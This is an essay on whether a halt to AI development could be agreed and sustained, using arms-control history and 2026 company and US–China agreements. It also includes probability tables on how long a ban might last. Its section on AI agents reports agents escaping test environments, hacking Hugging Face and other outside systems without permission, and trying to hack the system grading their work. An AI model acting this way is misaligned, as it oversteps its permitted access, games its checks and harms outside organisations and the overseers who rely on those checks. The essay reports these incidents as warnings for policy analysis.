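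The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to put nuclear weapons in orbit. An American nuclear test in space in 1962 had already damaged several satellites. Both superpowers could have put such weapons in orbit, but they had little reason to, because missiles on the ground were cheaper, more accurate and easier to control. The Soviet Union still built the weapon it wanted, a missile that would fly part of the way round the Earth and come down before completing an orbit, and the United States accepted that this did not break the treaty. In 2024 the American government said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. If that is true, a state now has a reason to break the ban, which will be seriously tested for the first time.

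The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 gave up more in one respect, because rival laboratories badly wanted the results. Their voluntary halt lasted about eight months, and the restrictions that followed slowed some experiments for several years. Two American teams were racing to copy the gene for insulin. One used a piece of DNA that the authorities had not yet approved, then destroyed the work. The other flew to a British military laboratory to do an experiment that required the highest level of containment. Scientists still mostly followed the rules, and the American government soon relaxed them because the feared accidents had not happened. The rules had no effect on the secret Soviet weapons programme, which used the same techniques to make germs more dangerous.

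The most recent case concerns mirror-image bacteria. Many of the molecules of life could exist in either of two mirror-image forms, but all known organisms use the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards making one, warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. They asked researchers not to make one without strong evidence that it would be safe, though no treaty forbids it. The argument for halting superintelligence is similar, because it too concerns something that nobody has built and that could kill its makers along with everyone else. But the scientists expected a mirror bacterium to be at least ten years away, no government is known to want one, and their proposal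 would still allow the mirror-image molecules that drug companies want.

These cases show that people can act on a forecast, but no powerful state in them gave up something it thought it needed. A ban can fail when a state wants the weapon. In 1925, governments meeting in Geneva banned the use of germs in war, which hardly anybody had tried. Japan signed the agreement but did not ratify it, and in 1940 it attacked Chinese cities with plague.

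Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's approval, under the same convention that produced the ban on blinding lasers. They went more than ten years without agreeing on a treaty, longer than the laser ban took from first proposal to signature. In both cases, campaigners wanted a ban before the weapons were in wide use. The big difference is that several major armies think they need autonomous weapons.

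AI is much more like autonomous weapons than like lasers or mirror bacteria in this respect, and it is also worth far more money. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market depended on expectations about AI.

### What the companies promised in September 2026

According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026), Anthropic said in June that a meaningful pause would need agreement among several well-funded companies at the front of the field, and rules on what would start and end it and who would oversee it. Anthropic said a pause by one company would be easier but would mostly change who was in the lead.

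The heads of four leading companies then all endorsed slower development on a single day, 12 September. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported what each of them said, and Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported what they offered to do about it:

| | What he said | What he promised that day |
|---|---|---|
| **Dario Amodei, Anthropic** | "We must slow the pace" of improving AI models | To give outside evaluators the access an employee has, whatever other companies do |
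| **Sam Altman, OpenAI** | He agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" | To admit outside evaluators too |
| **Elon Musk, xAI (now part of SpaceX)** | "Dario is right" | Nothing specific |
| **Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind** | The direction is correct, but "the details need working through" | Nothing specific |

The firm promises were therefore about inspection. As Berkowitz pointed out, the four had not yet agreed what "slow" meant. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and called them the key to verifying any promise to slow down. This is a real step, since the 1972 ban on biological weapons still has nothing similar, but the evaluators can't check a limit on speed until the four agree on one.

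Amodei set two conditions for a slowdown. Companies in democratic countries would have to slow down together, and he thought some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without the government's help. Their slowdown would also be "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes", because Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed by more than that. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, but the best Chinese models that anyone can download trail the leaders by only some months. Unless American companies can lengthen their lead, for instance because chip controls hold China back, they can slow down for a year or two within Amodei's limit only if China slows down too.

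Rival AI companies did hold back a little on their own, without a treaty. OpenAI said in August that it would slow work on its newest model, Astra, over worries about cyberattacks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported a partial pause at Anthropic in early September. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hoped that such voluntary slowdowns would become "commonplace until shared safety bars are established", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). Nobody outside the companies knows how much progress they gave up.

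Some people doubted them. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei's argument amounted to stopping freely downloadable AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the call was a bid to write the industry's rules or an election trick. The dare is unfair to companies in a stag hunt, but it is a reasonable test of whether they would give anything up.

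On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name that Trump now prefers for all AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of safeguards:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems.
2. An internal team that checks these controls.
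3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that oversees the rest.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed Trump's AI "constitution", which doesn't limit how fast they can develop AI and creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", while Amodei called it only "a start". Three weeks earlier, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) had described AI leaders who wanted governments or rivals to impose restraint on everyone, but the constitution leaves the companies to restrain themselves.

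By November, Amodei had reported that outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, and he had proposed a law that would include speed limits to stop AI from taking over AI research completely. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports several of the proposed rules but objects that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and leads others to race.

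### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in late September. At the opening, Xi said that the two countries should ensure that AI "is always under human control". The White House then published a fact sheet announcing a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would meet by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue and the channel in a one-page statement with few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). It added that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on communicating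 in a crisis.

The closest precedent is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in June 1963, which did not limit weapons either. The partial test ban followed within two months, which suggests that modest agreements can lead to larger ones, though neither agreement ended the nuclear arms race.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump warned against regulation that could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control and cooperation on safety. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This would go further than the November 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

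It is hard to tell how much further, because the claim rests on Bessent's account, and he described the agreement in two different ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. If the rule covers every decision, it would forbid the automatic guns that warships already use to shoot down incoming missiles. If it covers only major operations, the depth of cooperation is close to zero, because no army today would start one without a person's order.

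None of these agreements limits how large a model anyone may train, the number of chips, how much AI research a company may hand over to AI, or which models it may release. In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the American government tightened its own controls on China's access to chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with competition and American companies needed to keep their lead.

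Sarah Kreps, whose paper defended a faster race, told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Her view fits the record of the earlier bans. The two governments have so far agreed on measures that require them to give up little.

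### AI agents as a warning

In 2026, several companies disclosed that AI agents they were testing had escaped from closed environments. In the most serious case, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei writes that individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and that the agents tried to hack the system grading their work. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta reported a similar incident.

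State lawmakers called this behaviour "a warning shot to us all" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). The incidents changed what companies did. Amodei gives the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down, Anthropic paused some training, and the White House accord specifically calls for companies to prevent unintended hacking. The effect on the two presidents is harder to see. Trump said in the same month that "whoever wins with AI wins". Unlike the missile crisis, which frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev themselves, this year's incidents mainly frightened engineers and company heads.

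There are three reasons to doubt that such incidents will do for AI what the ozone hole did for CFCs. One is that people can honestly interpret them in different ways. Altman told Axios (2026) that he would not base the case for caution on Hugging Face, because people can project anything onto a single incident, and that the speed of progress was a better reason. Suppose a president thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a superintelligence would escape control, and would want a treaty if the chance were above 10 per cent. An incident would move him past 10 per cent only if it was a little more than twice as likely in a world where control fails as in one where it holds. Someone who blames the incident on a badly built test environment will think it about equally likely in both, so it will not change his mind.

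The attack also did little damage. Amodei says it is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt, but that more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. The most persuasive warning would do great harm without being the final disaster, and nobody can ensure that such a warning comes first. Companies may also ignore smaller internal warnings. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems.

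The third is that a warning can speed up a race. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, President Truman responded within five months by ordering work on the hydrogen bomb. Bessent drew a similar lesson from cyberattacks that use Chinese AI models, calling America's technological lead the best defence against them. An incident favours a treaty if it shows that AI is dangerous to everybody, but favours racing if it shows that a rival's AI is dangerous. The same attack could be interpreted either way, especially if nobody knows at first whether a person ordered it.

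It is too early to say that the incidents have failed as warnings. Governments took two years to agree on a treaty after the discovery of the ozone hole, and the agent attacks happened only months ago.

### What would show that governments can act in time

The simplest test of whether states will act before a disaster is a conditional agreement. OpenAI has called on governments to set shared safety bars "for when and how development should slow or stop", and Anthropic's June conditions also included agreed triggers. Washington and Beijing could agree now to stop training models above a fixed size for six months if a certain kind of event occurred, such as an AI system copying itself onto outside computers and resisting removal. Neither would have to give anything up unless the event happened. A government that refused even this would probably not stop after a real warning either. If both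 signed, they would have done the slow part of the work and settled what counts as a warning before one came. Inspectors would still need to be in place before the event, because six months is too short to build a verification system.

If one government used the incident channel to report an escape by its own country's AI that the other had not noticed, that would be strong evidence that it saw such events as a shared danger. If each reported only the other's failures, the channel would be another place for them to argue.

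The cases here suggest that early bans succeed when no major power cares much about what it gives up. Historians could test this by collecting every serious attempt to ban a weapon or technology before it had done much harm, including the attempts that failed, and recording how much each major power wanted it at the time. One clear case of rivals giving up something they both thought vital because of a forecast would be better evidence for an AI treaty than another dozen cases like blinding lasers. If a thorough search found many attempts at this kind of ban and no successes, the sceptics would have a much stronger case than they do from Hiroshima and the ozone hole.

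## Does restraint last long enough?

If Washington and Beijing did stop the race before a disaster, they would have to keep it stopped. According to the selection argument, the least restrained competitors spread and displace the rest, but the argument includes no date for this. It requires only that one country or company eventually break the halt and profit from it, so a halt that lasts five years, or fifty, doesn't refute it.

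### The arithmetic of a permanent ban

Let *h* be the chance, in any given year, that somebody breaks a ban and gains an advantage that the others can neither take away nor match without racing too. A defector who gains little doesn't count, which is why the nuclear treaty could outlive North Korea's departure. If *h* is the same every year, the ban has a (1 − *h*)ᵗ chance of surviving for *t* years:

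| Yearly chance of collapse | Survives 10 years | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 60% | 0.6% | Practically 0 |
| **1%** | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| **0.1%** | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| **0.01%** | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A ban with a 1 per cent risk of failing each year will more likely than not fail within 70 years. A ban needs a yearly risk of about one in 10,000 to have a nine in ten chance of lasting a thousand years. A short pause is much more likely to hold. At a yearly risk of 1 per cent, a five-year pause has a 95 per cent chance of lasting, and even at 5 per cent it has a 77 per cent chance.

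If *h* never falls below some fixed level above zero, however small, the ban is certain to fail eventually. The selection argument depends on this assumption, which we can judge only by looking at how long agreements have lasted and why they ended.

### Three arms treaties that ended

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to stop building battleships for ten years and to cap their existing fleets. Japan could keep 60 tons of battleship for every 100 tons that Britain and the United States could each keep. A second treaty in 1930 extended the building ban to 1936. The Japanese navy resented its smaller share, and its hardliners gained influence after Japan seized Manchuria in 1931. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Japan was already designing the *Yamato*, the heaviest battleship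 ever built, and began building it in 1937.

The limits had not fully restrained navies even before then. Italy built cruisers heavier than the treaty allowed and underreported their weight. The treaty also let the United States and Japan convert some half-built battleships and battlecruisers into aircraft carriers. Two of Japan's conversions, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. An agreement that limited one way of building powerful AI could likewise shift effort to another that turned out to matter more.

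Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in December 1987. It banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. American officials also complained that China, which had never signed, had built a large force of such missiles. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019, and sixteen days later it tested a land-based cruise missile that the treaty would have banned.

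New START, signed in 2010, capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces at 1,550 deployed warheads each. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The two governments extended the treaty for five years in 2021, the only extension its text allowed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, Putin set two conditions for returning: an end to American support for Ukraine, and French and British participation in arms control. He also said that Russia would stay within the limits. The American government found that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024 but had not broken it on a large scale.

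In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for one more year if the United States did the same. Trump called this a "good idea", but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that his government never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would keep to the old limits for as long as the United States did. Later that month an American official, Christopher Yeaw, said that his country was "no longer bound" by them, according to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster.

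Little has replaced the treaty. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). In November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement set out no steps towards limits. On the morning of the meeting, Trump told Fox News that China would stop its build-up if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he said would be hard for him to do. Putin said afterwards that the declaration would not force any country to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

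Each of the three treaties fixed a balance between particular countries, and each ended after that balance had shifted. Japan had grown more ambitious than its share allowed. China had become a missile power outside the 1987 treaty, and by 2026 the United States wanted a new nuclear treaty to cover Chinese weapons too. A pause agreed by the United States and China could end in a similar way if a third country nearly caught up with them.

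### The return of the landmine

Five countries have recently left the ban on anti-personnel landmines, which had seemed secure. In 1997, 122 governments signed the treaty. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 94 countries have since finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all. Russia never joined and has used mines heavily in Ukraine.

Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia gave notice on 27 June 2025 that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, followed by Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). Each withdrawal took effect six months later. Ukraine could not legally withdraw during a war, so it announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the other members say its terms don't allow this. Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) adds that Finland,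 Lithuania and Poland plan to make new mines. It also reports that in December 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, lifted most of the restrictions that the United States, which never joined the treaty, had placed on itself.

Finland joined the Mine Ban Treaty in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines. By October 2026 it was planning to acquire a million new ones (Overton 2026, *Finland's plan for one million landmines threatens civilians*). *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* ("From dispensable to necessary?"), a study by the Swedish defence research agency FOI, links the reversal to political shifts in Finland and the United States and to Finland's population and economy, but above all to what Finns concluded about Russian tactics from the war in Ukraine.

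This is the closest historical example of the selection argument. A rival that accepted no restraint seemed to gain from the weapon, and its neighbours copied it. But the copying has not spread far. The five countries that left the treaty all border Russia. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed, and the treaty still has 162 members. The first exits came almost 27 years after it took effect. With AI, however, distance would not protect any country, because a superintelligence in one could threaten all the others.

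### Antarctica and the Great Lakes

Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlap. In 1952, Argentines fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party trying to land there. In 1959, twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed a treaty that bans military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent and sets the territorial claims aside. The leading members may inspect any station at any time. When Argentina and Britain fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982, both kept to the treaty.

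The rules have also become stricter. In 1988 the members agreed on terms for mining, but Australia and France refused to ratify them, and in 1991 the members banned mining instead. They can't easily reopen that ban before 2048. Once the treaty had been in force for thirty years, any leading member could call a conference to review it, but none has. The main reason to doubt Antarctica as a precedent is that nobody has had much to gain there so far. Drilling through moving ice thousands of kilometres from any market would have lost money. If that changes, perhaps because Russian surveys find oil that someone can extract at a profit, the treaty will face its hardest test yet.

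A much older agreement limited warships that both sides had wanted. The United States and Britain fought for control of the Great Lakes in the War of 1812, and in 1817 they agreed to keep only a few small warships there, each with a single cannon. In 1864, after Confederates had raided American territory from Canada, the United States gave notice that it would leave, but it withdrew the notice the next spring. The agreement is still in force after 209 years, probably because the rivalry died out and neither country wanted the ships any more.

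Counting from signature, these agreements give some very rough rates of collapse:

| Agreements counted | Collapses | Years in total | Yearly rate | Survives 10 years | Survives 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The three that ended** | 3 | 62 | 4.8% | 61% | 0.7% |
| **Also landmines and Antarctica** | 3 | 158 | 1.9% | 83% | 15% |
| **Also the Great Lakes** | 3 | 367 | 0.8% | 92% | 44% |

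The top row is too pessimistic because it includes only failures, and the other rows are generous in counting the landmine ban as intact. The six agreements are also not a fair sample, because they were picked for being well remembered. Still, the table shows which forecasts depend most on the choice of cases. Adding one agreement from 1817 triples the estimated chance of lasting a century, but raises the chance of lasting a decade only from 83 to 92 per cent. These cases can therefore help us estimate whether a pause would last ten years, but are almost no help in judging whether a ban would last a thousand.

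### Whether age makes an agreement safer

Agreements can weaken over time. Power shifts between countries while the terms stay the same, new weapons make old limits irrelevant, and clauses expire. Inspections under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had been over for 13 years when the United States first accused Russia of breaking it. Other agreements have grown stronger. Countries tightened the rules governing Antarctica, and in 1995 the members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, originally set to run for 25 years, extended it indefinitely.

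Old treaties may be less likely to collapse because the fragile ones broke early, not because age itself protects them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all agreements have a 10 per cent chance of collapse each year and the other half a 1 per cent chance. The average annual risk for new agreements is 5.5 per cent. After 20 years most of the fragile ones have collapsed, and the average for the survivors is about 2.2 per cent, although no single agreement has become safer. An old treaty is still a better bet than a new one, but negotiators can't assume that a new treaty will become safer as it ages.

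To last for good, an agreement needs a yearly risk that falls, and it has to fall quickly:

- If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every 20 years, the agreement has about a 75 per cent chance of lasting for ever.
- If it is one in 100 in the first year, one in 101 in the second and so on, the agreement has a 50 per cent chance of lasting a century and a 9 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. It is certain to fail eventually.

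So a risk that is never zero isn't enough to establish the selection argument. Defenders of a permanent ban can argue that norms and enforcement will bring the risk down, and history gives them some support. Exporters tightened the nuclear rules after India's test in 1974, and the rivalry on the Great Lakes ended altogether. But that evidence covers decades, or two centuries at most, and the two kinds of decline in the list above would look much the same over such a period. The claim that the risk would fall fast enough for ever therefore rests on argument alone.

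There is also reason to expect that the risk of an AI ban failing would rise, since better algorithms would let ever smaller groups build dangerous systems in secret. If the risk starts at 1 per cent a year but doubles every five years, the ban has about a 35 per cent chance of lasting 20 years, compared with 82 per cent if the risk stays at 1 per cent. A treaty could offset this by tightening its limits over time, as the ozone treaty did, but governments would have to agree to each change.

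### What a delay is worth

A halt that is bound to fail can still be worth having if people use the time. Suppose that building a superintelligence today carries a 20 per cent chance of disaster, and that safety research cuts this chance by some fraction each year. A ban holds until it collapses, and then somebody builds at once. The chance of disaster, averaged over all the times when the ban might collapse, is:

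| Yearly chance that the ban collapses | Research cuts the danger by 20% a year | Research cuts it by 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 1.0% | 6.7% |
| **5%** | 4.2% | 14.5% |
| **20%** | 11.1% | 18.5% |

A ban with a 5 per cent risk of collapsing each year has almost no chance of lasting a century, but it cuts the danger by almost four fifths if safety research goes well. If the research goes slowly, a fragile ban achieves very little. The speed of research therefore matters at least as much as the strength of the treaty. A halt could slow that research if scientists need the most advanced systems to study how they fail.

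Progress can also build up during a pause. Chip factories and researchers would carry on during a halt to large training runs, so the first new model afterwards might be a much bigger jump than any before it. If algorithms improved threefold each year during a five-year halt, a training run of a given size would then be equivalent to one 243 times as large before the halt. Developers might also rush. If that doubled the danger, the 4.2 per cent in the table would become 8.3 per cent, which is still well below 20 per cent.

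Past delays are mixed evidence. The biologists of the 1970s used their eight-month halt to write safety rules, though their question was narrow. The naval powers saved a great deal of money during their 14 years of limits, but they didn't settle their quarrels in the Pacific, and Japan and the United States were at war within five years of the limits lapsing. No one has yet shown that researchers could make superintelligence safe in any given number of years, so the numbers in the table are based on argument.

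Safety research alone would also answer only part of the fatalist's case. It could stop the first superintelligence from escaping control, but not prevent competition among the many AI systems that came later, which is what worries Hendrycks. To prevent that, governments would have to use the delay to build institutions that could police the technology once it existed. The Antarctic mining ban is a modest example, in which treaty members used a quiet period to agree on stricter rules before anyone had a stake in breaking them.

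### An authority that nobody can defy

The most complete reply is to end the competition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making body at the highest level, which can prevent threats to its own supremacy. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. A coalition of states could also serve as one if it acted in unison and no outsider could resist it. In 2004 Bostrom argued that if evolution among competing agents threatened to eliminate what people value, only a singleton could reliably redirect that evolution. In the terms used above, a singleton would drive *h* close to zero, because it could stop any defector before the defector benefited.

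An authority that controlled only the supply of advanced chips and the data centres that use them could prevent a race to superintelligence while countries kept competing in other areas, such as trade and sport. The fewer chips dangerous AI requires, the more power the authority would need. If a few hundred were enough, inspectors might have to monitor nearly everyone.

The Tokugawa shoguns ended more than a century of civil war in Japan and kept the peace for some 250 years, much longer than any arms treaty between great powers has lasted. Most modern states have also stopped their citizens from raising private armies. These cases are good evidence that a dominant power can suspend competition inside its own borders, but the shoguns' fall after Commodore Perry arrived shows that an outsider can restart it. A worldwide authority would have no outsiders, but it could still break apart from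 within, as empires often have. Nobody has ever tried one, so the claim that it would last rests on argument.

A singleton would concentrate power to an unprecedented degree. If a cruel or mistaken government rules one country, people can flee it, and its rivals can outdo or defeat it. A singleton would have no rivals, so its mistakes could last as long as its rule. Katzke and Futerman feared that victory in the race would put overwhelming power in a few hands, and a coalition strong enough to ban the race permanently would pose the same danger.

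Some of that danger would go away if the coalition policed AI only until researchers had made it safe, and then gave up its powers. Its members could write an end date into the treaty and divide control of the inspectors so that none could act alone. But if the coalition were strong enough to stop every defector, nobody outside it could make it give up those powers. People would have to rely on its members to check one another, and the more evenly they shared power, the easier it would be for one to break away and restart the race.
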